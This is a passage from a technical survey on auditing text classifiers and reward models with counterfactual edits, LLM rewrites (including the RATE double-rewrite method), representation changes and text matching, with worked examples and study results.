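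iFlip had a flip rate of 99.6% on film reviews, compared with 92.4% for a single prompt, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 edited the texts, BERT classified them and written critiques served as feedback. The rate rose from 41.6% to 90.0% on news topics and from 53.4% to 68.0% on SNLI, where Llama edited the second sentence of each pair. Wang and colleagues measure minimality by comparing the embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of the original and edited texts, with higher similarity indicating a smaller change. Similarity fell from 0.707 to 0.527 on news topics, so some of the extra flips there came from larger edits. It rose slightly on film reviews, from 0.868 to 0.895.

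Repeated attempts seem to matter more than the content of the feedback. With the smaller OLMo2-7B as editor, a single prompt flipped 30.8% of the news labels, and repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74.2%. Naming the words that SHAP ranked most important raised this to 80.2%, but naming random words raised it almost as much, to 79.4%. When the model edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs, random words did better than SHAP's choices (67.2% versus 58.7%). A successful iFlip edit therefore does not confirm the importance scores that went into it.

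Stopping at the first success helped too. When the researchers let the model continue, it sometimes undid a flip that it had already achieved.

### Models that edit texts to change their own decisions

If the classifier is a general language model, it can write the edit for its own decision. To test the edit, one can give the edited text to the same model in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier answer, and check whether the label changes. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that models sometimes struggled to produce such edits, and that when they did produce them, they often didn't give the edited text the intended label.

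A larger study suggests that the flip rate depends heavily on model size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On film reviews with a plain prompt, the flip rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model to 82.4% for the largest, and from 16.6% to 94.0% for Qwen. Across all conditions, the rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling of model size.

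The researchers also compared the changes with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. On film reviews, about 30% of the smallest Qwen model's changes fell within those passages, compared with 58.5% for the largest. The largest model made the rest of its changes elsewhere either because it was responding to other cues or because it changed more than it needed to.

Kalyvas and colleagues report that when a model first lists the decisive words, its edits become smaller and closer to the marked evidence but flip the label less often. Their results show fewer flips only in comparison with a variant that keeps the model's original answer in the conversation. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the edits flip the label 63% of the time with the list, 62% with the plain prompt and 65% with the original answer kept.

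The table gives results for film reviews. The collections of reviews and the measures of edit size differ, so only the flip rates are roughly comparable.

| Who writes the edit | Classifier | Flip rate | Size of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE's trained editor | RoBERTa | 100% | 0.173 of the words changed |
| GPT-4 with three prompts (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | DistilBERT | 98.0% | Distance of 0.415 |
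| Llama 3.3 70B with written critiques (iFlip) | BERT | 99.6% | Similarity of meaning 0.895 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with a plain prompt (Kalyvas and colleagues) | The same model | 94.0% | Closeness of 0.780, or a distance of 0.220 |

Nobody knows how far the edits in these studies were from the true minimum, because there are too many possible texts to search. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by turning small tables into sentences. In one task, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask the model about all of them and calculate the smallest change that would flip each answer. Two similar tasks were about house prices and heart disease.

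When asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the seven models nearly always succeeded but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped every answer, but on house prices its changes exceeded the minimum by an average of 42% of the data's range. To make a house expensive, it often chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the changes were the smallest possible.

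When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models often made changes that were too small to flip the decision instead. On the income task, the average flip rate fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. The successful changes were close to minimal, but no model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the model's decisions were too unstable to predict, but when they reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91.4% of the failed changes failed under every wording. The second was that models couldn't calculate the distances, but o3 did so perfectly in a separate test. In 30 chains of reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answer. The model reasoned instead about an outside classifier that it could not consult. Telling the model to predict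 its own answers raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Mayne's group found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, which seems to conflict with the later study. The tasks may explain the difference. To flip the classification of a film review, a model must identify the words that express an opinion, but its edit can be larger than necessary. To find a minimal change in age or floor area, it must locate its own decision threshold. The flip rates of Kalyvas and colleagues are therefore evidence that large models can identify cues that change their decisions, but much weaker evidence that they can find the smallest sufficient edit. Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

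### What a flip proves

A flip proves only that the edit as a whole is enough to change the label of that text. Kalyvas and colleagues use this review in their prompts: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Their examples include two edits of it. Both make the film engaging and enjoyable, but the first also calls it "pleasantly surprising", while the second says it "managed to engage the audience". By MiCE's measure, the first changes 0.64 of the review and the second 0.27.

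Much smaller edits may exist. Suppose a simple classifier starts each review at 2 points, subtracts 2 each for "dull" and "failed" and 1 for "predictable", and adds 2 each for "charming" and "managed" and 1 for "inventive". It ignores all other words and labels a review positive if the total is above zero.

| Edit | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | Negative |
| "dull" → "charming" | 1 | Positive |
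| "failed" → "managed" | 1 | Positive |
| "predictable" → "inventive" | −1 | Negative |
| "dull" → "charming" and "predictable" → "inventive" | 3 | Positive |
| "predictable" → "inventive" and "failed" → "tried" | 1 | Positive |

Two edits are the smallest possible, since each changes one word. An auditor who sees only one of them would attribute the decision to the film being dull (the first edit) or to its failure to reach the audience (the second), although both cues matter equally here. "Predictable" also lowers the score, but neither edit changes that word.

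The edit to "dull" and "predictable" flips the label, but its second change is unnecessary. Undoing each change in turn and querying the classifier again reveals this. The same check finds nothing to remove from the last edit in the table, because neither of its changes works alone, but that edit is still twice as large as necessary. A set of changes can be minimal, in that no part of it is enough, without being the smallest set that works. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes these two standards.

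An edit that flips the label of one review may not flip the label of another. If the review also called the acting "terrible", which lowers the score by 2 more points, replacing "dull" with "charming" would still add 4 points, but the score would only rise to −1 and the label would stay negative.

The effect of an edit sometimes depends on the rest of the text. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, in which the output is 1 if the first two are both present or if the third is. When only the first is present, adding either of the others changes the output to 1, but adding the second works only because the first is there, while adding the third always works. They propose reporting which features must stay the same, as well as which must change, for an edit to be guaranteed to work. They can compute these guarantees for classifiers that take a fixed list of features.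 A text has no such list, so an auditor has to repeat the edit in many texts.

### Changes that leave the label alone

Auditors often want to show that a cue does not matter, which requires changes to the text that do not change the label. A semifactual describes such a change in an "even if" statement. *Even if Explanations* (2023) discusses the example of Philip, who has an allergic reaction after eating an ice-cream sundae and would still have had one even if he had chosen the banana split. According to *Even-if Explanations* (2024), a semifactual is more convincing when it describes a larger change.

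A semifactual does not show that a cue is irrelevant. A bank's system might grant a loan at an income of $80,000 as well as at $100,000, even if income is the main factor in its decision. *NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter kind of statement, the alterfactual, to text classifiers. In an alterfactual, an apparently irrelevant cue changes as much as possible while the output barely changes, as in "no matter what your race is, you would get the loan".

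The method ranks the words of a text by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the predicted label. Starting with the least important, it replaces words with opposites from a dictionary-like database or from GPT-3.5. It keeps a replacement only if the label stays the same, the probability shifts by at most 0.05 and the text remains similar overall. On four datasets and three classifiers, it found an alterfactual for 68% to 96% of texts. Replacing one word was enough to count as a success, and the method looks for words that already seem unimportant, so these rates are weak evidence of how much of a text a classifier ignores.

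Redundant words can mislead an auditor here, as they can when the auditor deletes words one at a time. One alterfactual, an edit that keeps the label the same, turns "Your comment makes no sense and is incoherent" into "makes no sense and is coherent". The word "incoherent" may have no effect on the classifier's output, or "makes no sense" may already be enough for the label.

Failing to find a flip is also only weak evidence that a cue doesn't matter, because the search may have been too limited. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) generates flips and semifactuals for reward models by changing attributes of the answers the model compares, and notes that nothing guarantees a flip for any given comparison.

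Alterfactuals are more informative when the auditor chooses the cue in advance and tries it on many texts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced only gendered words, the alterfactuals succeeded less often for classifiers with more gender bias by a separate measure (correlation −0.74). They then told people how often swapping the gendered words in 500 comments left each of two classifiers' decisions unchanged, and asked which classifier was less biased. People chose correctly more often than chance, even when the measured biases were as close as 5.5% and 0.7%.

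## Rewriting a text to change one attribute

An auditor who wants to measure an average effect rather than find a minimal edit has to make the same change in many texts. For some attributes, such as an applicant's gender, swapping words from a list may be enough. Tone and helpfulness are spread over a whole text, so the practical way to change them in thousands of texts is to have a language model rewrite each one.

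### Writing the instruction

Gat and colleagues derive the prompt from a causal graph. It gives the target attribute's current and new values and lists the confounders that the model must not change. It can also list the mediators as attributes that may change as a result. An auditor who wants the direct effect lists the mediators with the confounders instead. In the graph of job applicants above, a prompt to raise an applicant's education would hold age and gender fixed and let work history change.

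One published example is the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." A good rewrite that makes the service positive is "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." If the rewrite also dropped the mention of decor, the classifier's new output would reflect both changes.

For each text, the estimated effect is the classifier's output with the attribute minus its output without it. Suppose a classifier predicts a star rating, and the target attribute is good rather than bad service. The rating of the review above rises from 3.0 to 4.5 after the rewrite, an effect of 1.5. The rating of a review that praises the service falls from 5.0 to 4.0 when the rewrite turns the praise into a complaint, an effect of 1.0. A review that doesn't mention service needs two rewrites, one with good service (4.2) and one with bad (3.4), for an effect of 0.8. The average effect over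 the three reviews is 1.1.

Gat and colleagues also tried generating ten rewrites per text and averaging the results. They measured the error as the distance from effects computed with human-written edits. The error fell from 0.30 to 0.28 with ChatGPT in 2023, given three examples in its prompt, and from 0.28 to 0.24 with a small model they had trained on human edits. Averaging reduces the effect of accidental changes that differ from one rewrite to the next, but not of changes the model makes every time, such as correcting spelling.

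### What else the rewriter changes

A prompt can hold fixed only the confounders its writer thought to list. *RATE* reports that GPT-4o, when told to change the sentiment or length of a text and "nothing" else, nearly always corrected typos too. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it until the researchers added an instruction not to.

Some texts have no clear value of the target attribute. For example, when a user asked how to fold clothes uniformly, a chatbot asked whether they wanted the clothes always the same size or perfectly square. That reply is neutral, but after two sentiment rewrites the options were "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". The researchers read samples to look for such cases and used only datasets where the attribute made sense throughout.

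A rewrite can change other features of a text more than the one the auditor asked to change. In one sample, a chatbot says it doesn't understand the term "task rabbit" and asks for clarification. GPT-4o's rewrite, which was meant to sound more positive, explains what Task Rabbit is. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.077 and the rewrite 0.108, but much of that gain probably comes from answering the question rather than from the friendlier tone.

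### Rewriting twice

*RATE* deals with these habits by rewriting the text a second time, back to the original value of the attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out. In the Task Rabbit sample, the second rewrite is negative again but still explains the term. It scored 0.094, which reduces the estimated effect of sentiment from 0.031 to 0.014.

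Let Re(x, 1) be a rewrite of x that has the target attribute and Re(x, 0) one that lacks it. For a text that has the attribute to begin with, a single rewrite gives the estimate

f(x) − f(Re(x, 0)),

whereas *RATE* uses

f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0)).

For a text that lacks the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is f(Re(x, 1)) − f(x), and *RATE* uses

f(Re(x, 1)) − f(Re(Re(x, 1), 0)).

The mean effect over the texts with the attribute estimates what statisticians call the effect on the treated. The mean over the other texts estimates the effect on the untreated. The average effect over all texts is the mean of these two, weighted by the number of texts in each group. If the average effect is 0.5 in 200 texts with the attribute and 0.1 in 800 without it, the overall effect is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The group averages can differ a lot, since making a helpful answer unhelpful may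 lower the score more than making an unhelpful one helpful raises it. Auditors should decide which of the three averages they need.

The paper illustrates the method with an attribute that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel and left the others without typos. The reward model was FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3.

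| | Review with typos, starting with "It" | Clean review, starting with "My" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Score of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Score of the second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Effect of the vowel, one rewrite | −2.0 | 0 |
| Effect of the vowel, two rewrites | 0 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o removed the initial "It" from the first review and also fixed all the typos, which raised the score by 2.0 points. With only one rewrite, this gain from better spelling looks like a penalty for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite restored the "It" but not the typos, and the score didn't change. The additional rewrite adds a little noise, as the clean review shows. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost only about $60.

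One rewrite per text can be enough to estimate the average effect. Suppose rewriting by itself raises the score by b, and the true effect of the attribute is e. The single-rewrite estimate is then e − b for texts that start with the attribute and e + b for texts that start without it. If the two groups are equally large and b is the same in both, the errors cancel in the overall average. They don't cancel in the table, because b is 2.0 for the review with typos and 0 for the clean one.

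### Two assumptions, and how they fail

*RATE* proves that its estimates are right on average under two assumptions. Stating them requires dividing the off-target attributes into those the rewriter never changes (K) and those it may change (A).

1. **The errors don't depend on the direction.** After a rewrite, the altered attributes A follow the same distribution whether the rewriter was adding the target attribute or removing it.
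2. **The errors add to the score without interacting.** The output can be written as f(x) = g(T, K) + h(A), where T is the target attribute.

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then g(1, K) − g(0, K) plus the difference between two averages of h(A). Those averages are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel. The second assumption implies that g(1, K) − g(0, K) is also the true effect for the original text, whatever its typos or formatting contribute.

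A simple example breaks the first assumption. Suppose a rewriter adds an exclamation mark whenever it makes a review positive and removes any exclamation marks whenever it makes a review negative. A reward model's score doesn't depend on sentiment but drops by one point if the review has an exclamation mark. A positive review without one scores 5, its negative rewrite scores 5, and the second rewrite, now positive with an exclamation mark, scores 4. *RATE* therefore gives an effect of −1. The true effect is 0, which is the result for this review if the original is compared with its first rewrite.

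The paper's own samples show a similar problem. One chatbot answer lists what a degree in criminal justice is able to provide. The negative rewrite lists what the degree is unable to provide, and rewriting that to be positive restores the original claim. The three texts scored 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109. The claim changes every time the sentiment does, so a second rewrite can't separate the two, and *RATE* attributes the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment. *VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models that judge answers, treats this as a separate type of error, in which a rewrite meant to change only style also changes the content under evaluation. It argues that checks should keep such errors small relative to the intended change but need not remove them all.

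The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a reward model gives every text with typos a score of 0 and adds 2 points for positive sentiment only to texts without typos. If 30% of the texts have typos, the true average effect of sentiment is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The rewriter fixes all typos in both directions, so the first assumption holds, but *RATE* then compares only clean texts and reports an effect of 2. This kind of failure is likely when the output is a probability, because a text that already scores 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. Using the raw score before it is converted to a probability may help.

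The researchers describe the assumptions as merely sufficient, and say the theorem is meant to show that the approach can work. They also suggest an empirical check: varying how strongly the target attribute correlates with an off-target one in the data. If the errors don't cancel, the estimate should change. But in both constructed cases above, *RATE* gives the same wrong number for every text, so its estimate wouldn't change. Tests with a known right answer are more convincing.

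### Tests of the double rewrite

The vowel experiment can test these methods because the true effect of starting a review with a vowel should be close to zero. The researchers varied the share of misspelled words in the reviews that started with a vowel. As that share rose, the naive comparison of average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the *RATE* estimate stayed near zero.

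Another test measured the effect of length on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, which should respond to sentiment and hardly at all to length. It used samples of film reviews in which length and sentiment were correlated to different degrees. The samples ranged from one in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation increased, the naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the *RATE* estimate did not change.

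A plausible reason for the drift is that GPT-4o's rewrites express the sentiment more clearly than the originals. Shortening a long positive review would then raise its score, and lengthening a short negative one would lower its score. Both changes would make length appear to lower the score. When the long and short groups are each half positive and half negative, the effects on positive and negative reviews cancel.

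A third experiment used ArmoRM and a dataset of answers that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knew the true effect of helpfulness, but it should be positive and shouldn't depend on how the researchers sampled the data. The naive estimate grew as they chose samples in which helpful answers were increasingly complex on average. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the one from two rewrites varied less.

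These tests are good evidence that *RATE* removes the influence of typos and lopsided data. They are weaker evidence that it works for attributes like sentiment in a chatbot's answers, where the rewriter's side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite.

### Length bias in reward models

Researchers have long reported that reward models favor long answers. *RATE* evaluated leading reward models of 2024 using both the naive method and two rewrites. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. *RATE* concludes that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, since longer answers in ordinary data also tend to differ in other ways. The company NCSOFT had developed a reward model that tried to correct several biases of another, FsfairX. It reduced the length effect less than the naive estimates suggested, and may also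 have started to penalize complexity.

Other studies still find length bias, however. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to reward models and to language models acting as judges. They had GPT-4o exaggerate one attribute of an answer, then rewrite the result back, and counted how often a model preferred the exaggerated version. Models preferred the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the answer with lists 89.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for an indifferent model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also found that length bias persists in five high-quality reward models. These results are compatible with *RATE* if the bias is real but smaller than naive comparisons suggest.

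Making a text longer can also add information to it. *RATE* asked GPT-4o only for a longer or shorter answer. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the wordy version of a sentence about exercise adds jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day. A reward model that scores this version higher may be responding to the added details, and one that scores the short version higher may be penalizing padding. An auditor could separate the effects of length and information by asking for extra words without new information, and then for new information in the same number of words.

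Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs for each attribute, which helps distinguish a bias from a reasonable preference. The reward models' preference for lists mostly matched people's. For vague answers and jargon-heavy ones, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

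### Other ways to cancel the rewriter's habits

One alternative is to make both texts of a pair from the same original. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ask a model to write one version with the attribute and one without it, so that both have been rewritten once. They use three rewriters from different companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the way one model writes. This works less well when the original already lacks the attribute. The rewriter may then return it unchanged as the version without the attribute, leaving in typos that it may correct in the other version.

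The results also show how much an average effect depends on which texts it is averaged over. Of seven kinds of formatting, only bold type raised a leading reward model's scores across 512 varied prompts. Across 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, lists also raised the scores strongly.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a cue on two answers to the same prompt. They add the cue to the answer with the lower score, which should raise that score, and remove it from the other answer, which should lower that one. Suppose rewriting by itself adds b to any score and the cue's true effect is e. Adding the cue then changes the score by b + e, and removing it changes the score by b − e. Both changes are in the expected direction only if e is larger than b. The test rules out cues that seem to work only because the rewriter polishes the text, but it doesn't measure the size of the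 effect. When GPT-4o proposed cues to explain the scores of FsfairX, 45.6% passed when added, 43.5% when removed and 35.6% in both directions.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *Compared to What?*, which is that every edit to an attribute also changes the wording, and a model may react to the wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, which is not a statistically significant difference.

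Researchers have proposed comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because paraphrases that change more of the text can flip more answers. On one question about patient care, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of a small model's answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. The researchers then repeated an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had concluded that language models are sensitive to gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases, only 5 were significant. All 5 involved expressive language, such as exclamations, and came from the smaller of two Llama models from 2024.

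This is a serious objection to studies that report how often an answer flips, because flips in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. It matters less for a signed average like the one in *RATE*, where random reactions to wording mostly cancel over many texts. Yang and colleagues' own data illustrate the difference. They asked Qwen3-32B whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gendered words flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the subject from a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of "professor" by about 0.5. That shift was highly significant over 4,472 biographies, but too small to flip many answers.

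They also warn against reading too much into the null results. A hundred descriptions is a small sample. Paraphrasing a medical text may also change its meaning slightly, which would make the paraphrase baseline too high, so an effect that doesn't exceed it may still exist.

### Changing the representation instead of the text

Before language models could rewrite texts reliably, researchers looked for a way to avoid writing the counterfactual text. A classifier like BERT converts a text into a representation, a long list of numbers, and then computes the label from it. Researchers can change the attribute in this representation instead of in the text.

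Feder and colleagues took this route with CausaLM in 2020, when they judged that generating realistic counterfactual texts was still too hard in most cases. They continue BERT's training with two extra tasks. In their example of political commentary, the target attribute is the use of adjectives and the confounder is the politician. One task is to predict whether a hidden word is an adjective, and the other is to predict the politician's political orientation. The quantity that training minimizes is

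L = L(language) + L(confounder) − λ · L(target),

where each L on the right measures the errors on a task and λ sets the weight of the last one. Because of the minus sign, training pushes BERT toward representations from which nobody could tell where the adjectives were. The confounder's term keeps information about politicians in place. The estimated effect is the difference between the classifier's average output with the ordinary representation and with the altered one, summed over the labels without regard to sign. It measures what the presence of the attribute contributes, and can't tell positive adjectives from negative ones.

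Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, can switch an attribute from one value to another, and need no further training of BERT. They split the representation into two parts. One part, x∥, contains everything that a linear model could use to predict the attribute. For an attribute with two values this is a single direction among hundreds. The rest, x⊥, stays as it is. To give a text the new value z, they replace x∥ with

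W(z) · x⊥ + b(z),

the value that a linear regression predicts from x⊥ among real texts that have the value z. The result resembles the representation of a real text of that kind.

They tested the method on synthetic sentences about people's moods, where they could also edit the gender or race in the text itself. When mood was unrelated to these attributes in the training data, the classifier gave the altered representation the same label as the edited text about 83% of the time. When they trained it on data in which joyful sentences were mostly about women, or mostly about African Americans, agreement fell to 72% and 74% respectively. The method is therefore less faithful to individual texts when the classifier is biased. Its estimates of average effects were more accurate. For gender, it estimated an effect of 0.280 on the biased classifier, and the true effect was 0.225.

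For the classifier trained on balanced data, changing gender by editing the texts shifted the output by an average of 0.159, ignoring direction, while altering the representations shifted it by only 0.013. Changes in opposite directions do not cancel out in these averages, so the larger figure may consist mostly of reactions to wording, like those that Yang and colleagues found, which the regression smooths away. If so, 0.013 is the better estimate of the effect of gender, though 0.159 better describes what happens when someone edits a sentence.

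On real restaurant reviews, the method correctly ranked food, service, ambiance and noise by the effect of changing each from bad to good, but overstated the effects of food, service and ambiance. When people edited reviews to change the service from bad to good, the predicted rating rose by 1.36 stars, while the method estimated a rise of 2.02 stars by altering the representations. When a complaint was removed altogether, the method wrongly ranked ambiance above food.

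These methods take little compute, and they work for attributes that no sensible edit could change. However, they produce no text for the auditor to read, so off-target changes are much harder to notice in their lists of numbers than in a rewritten review where GPT-4o has also fixed the typos. The methods also depend on how the model stores the attribute. Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that a linear model can find it, and they note that adversarial training of the kind CausaLM uses has failed to remove such information completely. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and CausaLM also requires the classifier's training data, so an auditor can't use either on a system available only through a paid interface.

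## Pairing existing texts that differ in one feature

An auditor who can only query a classifier can also avoid rewriting, by comparing texts that already exist. For each text that has the cue, the auditor finds the most similar real text that lacks it, and the two form a matched pair. If x₁, …, x_N are the texts with the cue and m(xᵢ) is the match for xᵢ, the matching estimator is

(1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) − f(m(xᵢ))].

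The sum runs only over texts that have the cue, so this estimates the average effect on those texts. To include texts without the cue, the auditor also matches each of them to a text that has it. Gat and colleagues found that averaging over several matches improves the estimate, as averaging over several rewrites does.

In the toxicity example from the first section, an insult adds 0.6 to the score, an identity term adds nothing, and half of the comments with an identity term contain an insult. If every insulting comment gets an insulting match and every civil comment gets a civil one, the matching estimate is 0, which is correct. If one in ten of the insulting comments gets a civil match instead, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, which is still much closer to 0 than the naive difference of 0.24.

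### Why use real texts when a model can rewrite them

Somebody wrote each matched text, so it looks like the texts the classifier normally receives. A rewriter can introduce unwanted changes, such as correcting typos or answering a question in the text. Matching is also up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, according to Gat and colleagues. The auditor runs the classifier once on each text in the collection and can then use the stored outputs to study any number of cues. The same pairs can be used with any classifier, because the search for matches doesn't depend on the classifier's output.

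The disadvantage of pairing existing texts is larger off-target differences, because two reviews by different people usually differ in many more ways than a review and its rewrite do. The auditor also has to know which texts have the cue. This is easy to check for a word, but for an attribute such as tone, people or another classifier must first label the collection.

Studies disagree about which approach is more accurate. Toker and colleagues compared matching with rewriting by a language model on their synthetic texts, where the effects were known. The best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting. This advantage depended on the similarity measure, and with a general-purpose one the error of matching rose to 0.49. Gat and colleagues had found in 2023 that rewriting was more accurate on restaurant reviews. Toker's group suggest that this is because people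 had created the reference counterfactuals by editing the reviews, and language models are good at imitating such edits. In the synthetic data, the reference counterfactuals came from the same process as all the other texts, including the candidates for matching. In both studies, the more accurate method was the one whose texts most resembled the reference texts, so it is still unclear how the two compare on real texts.

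### Matching on the probability of a word

One early approach pairs texts that were equally likely to contain a word. Paul (2017), in *Feature Selection as Causal Inference*, applied propensity-score matching, a method from medicine and social science, to reviews of doctors, films and products. A propensity score is the probability that a person receives a treatment, given the person's known characteristics. In Paul's version, the "treatment" is a word w and the "person" is a document d, so the score is

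P(w | d − {w}),

the probability that w appears in d, given all the other words in d. Paul estimated it by training a separate logistic regression for each word.

His example is the word "drive-thru" in restaurant reviews. Fast-food restaurants get lower ratings, so the word is correlated with negative reviews even though it expresses no opinion. A review that discusses fast food has a high score for "drive-thru" whether or not it contains the word. Matching on the score therefore tends to compare fast-food reviews with each other, without anyone having to specify restaurant type as a confounder.

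Paul matched each document that contained a word with one that had a similar score but lacked the word, and tested whether the labels differed. In the reviews of doctors, "said" was more strongly associated with negative ratings than "horrible", because patients tend to use it when they recount problems with office staff. An ordinary chi-squared test ranked "said" fifth among all words. After matching, it ranked tenth, which is still surprisingly high.

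The formula for the test may be part of the reason. Paul used McNemar's test for paired data, which normally counts only the pairs whose labels differ and asks whether the text with the word is more often the negative one. The paper instead defines the test statistic as

(TN − CP)² / (TN + CP),

where TN is the number of negative documents with the word and CP is the number of positive documents without it. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and 80 documents are negative in each group. The word then makes no difference, but the formula gives (80 − 20)² / 100 = 36, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If Paul ran the test as the paper describes it, a neutral word could rank high just because it appears in complaints.

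Matching nevertheless picked better words in most comparisons. "Excellent" was among the top five words for all three kinds of review after matching, but for none with the chi-squared test. The words also transferred better to other kinds of review. In a summary measure of classification performance, the advantage over the chi-squared test averaged 0.021 when Paul tested on the same kind of review and 0.053 on another kind.

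### The objection to propensity scores

Two texts can have similar scores for unrelated reasons. In one of Paul's matched pairs, the reviews have scores of 0.2012 and 0.1959 for "said", but the first praises a doctor who "greets you warmly" and the second complains about a week of fruitless trips to a pharmacy.

King and Nielsen (2019) show in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that this is a general weakness. People with identical scores can have very different characteristics, so matching on the score can imitate only an experiment that assigns each person to a group by a coin flip. Matching on the characteristics themselves can imitate a more precise experiment, which pairs similar people and then flips a coin within each pair.

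They also show that stricter matching on the score can make the groups less alike. Once the two groups have similar scores, the remaining differences in score are a poor guide to differences in the characteristics. Discarding the pairs with the largest score differences then amounts to discarding pairs at random, and smaller groups differ more by chance. In their simplest example, the treated and untreated groups each contain one man and one woman, so they are perfectly balanced. Discarding one person at random from each group leaves a man to be compared with a woman half the time. In data from a study of civic education in Kenya, propensity-score matching left the groups less alike than before.

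Propensity scores can still be useful for estimating an average effect. If the model behind the scores is right and includes every confounder, differences between texts with equal scores cancel out on average, and King and Nielsen consider the method easier to justify when very many matched units remain. An auditor with 50,000 film reviews may therefore get a reasonable estimate. But the differences don't cancel for an individual effect, and a reader who inspects the pairs will find many that make no sense. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019), in *Matching with Text Data*, also report that propensity scores produce pairs of documents that are not comparable. Because people can judge a pair of texts by reading it, which is much harder with two rows of numbers, they had volunteers and paid online workers rate pairs of news articles from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (about the same event).

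Paul had already suggested matching documents directly on the similarity of their words, partly because training a model for every word in the vocabulary is slow.

### Matching on the surrounding words

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, match on the context of a word instead. Their aim was to separate genuine cues, such as "wonderful" in a film review, from spurious ones, such as "Spielberg". The method works as follows:

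1. Train a simple classifier, a logistic regression that gives each word a coefficient, and select the words with the largest positive or negative coefficients.
2. For each sentence s that contains a selected word w, remove w and keep the five words before it and the five after it. BERT converts this context into an embedding.
3. Among the sentences without w, find the one whose context is most similar, also with one word removed. Call it s*.
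4. Compare the labels that people gave to the two sentences, where 1 means positive and −1 means negative.

The estimated effect of w is the average over the N sentences that contain it:

τ(w) = (1/N) Σ (y(s) − y(s*)).

One pair matches the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with the negative "it's rare to see a movie that". Their labels differ by 1 − (−1) = 2, which suggests that "refreshing" is a genuine cue. Another pair matches "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so the difference is 0, which suggests that "spielberg" is spurious.

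The averages are much less clear than these pairs. In Wang and Culotta's opening illustration, the estimated effects of "masterpiece" and "enjoyable", which they consider genuine, were very similar to those of "spielberg" and "animated", which they consider spurious. The words differed more in how similar their matches were, so the researchers treated match quality as separate evidence.

They trained a second classifier to label words, rather than sentences, as spurious or genuine, using words that two people had labeled. Its inputs include the word's estimated effect, its original coefficient, the average similarity of the matches, the similarity of the five closest matches, and the similarity of the nearest positive and nearest negative sentence. The table shows how well the classifier did on words not seen in training. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random genuine word above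 a random spurious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Texts | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
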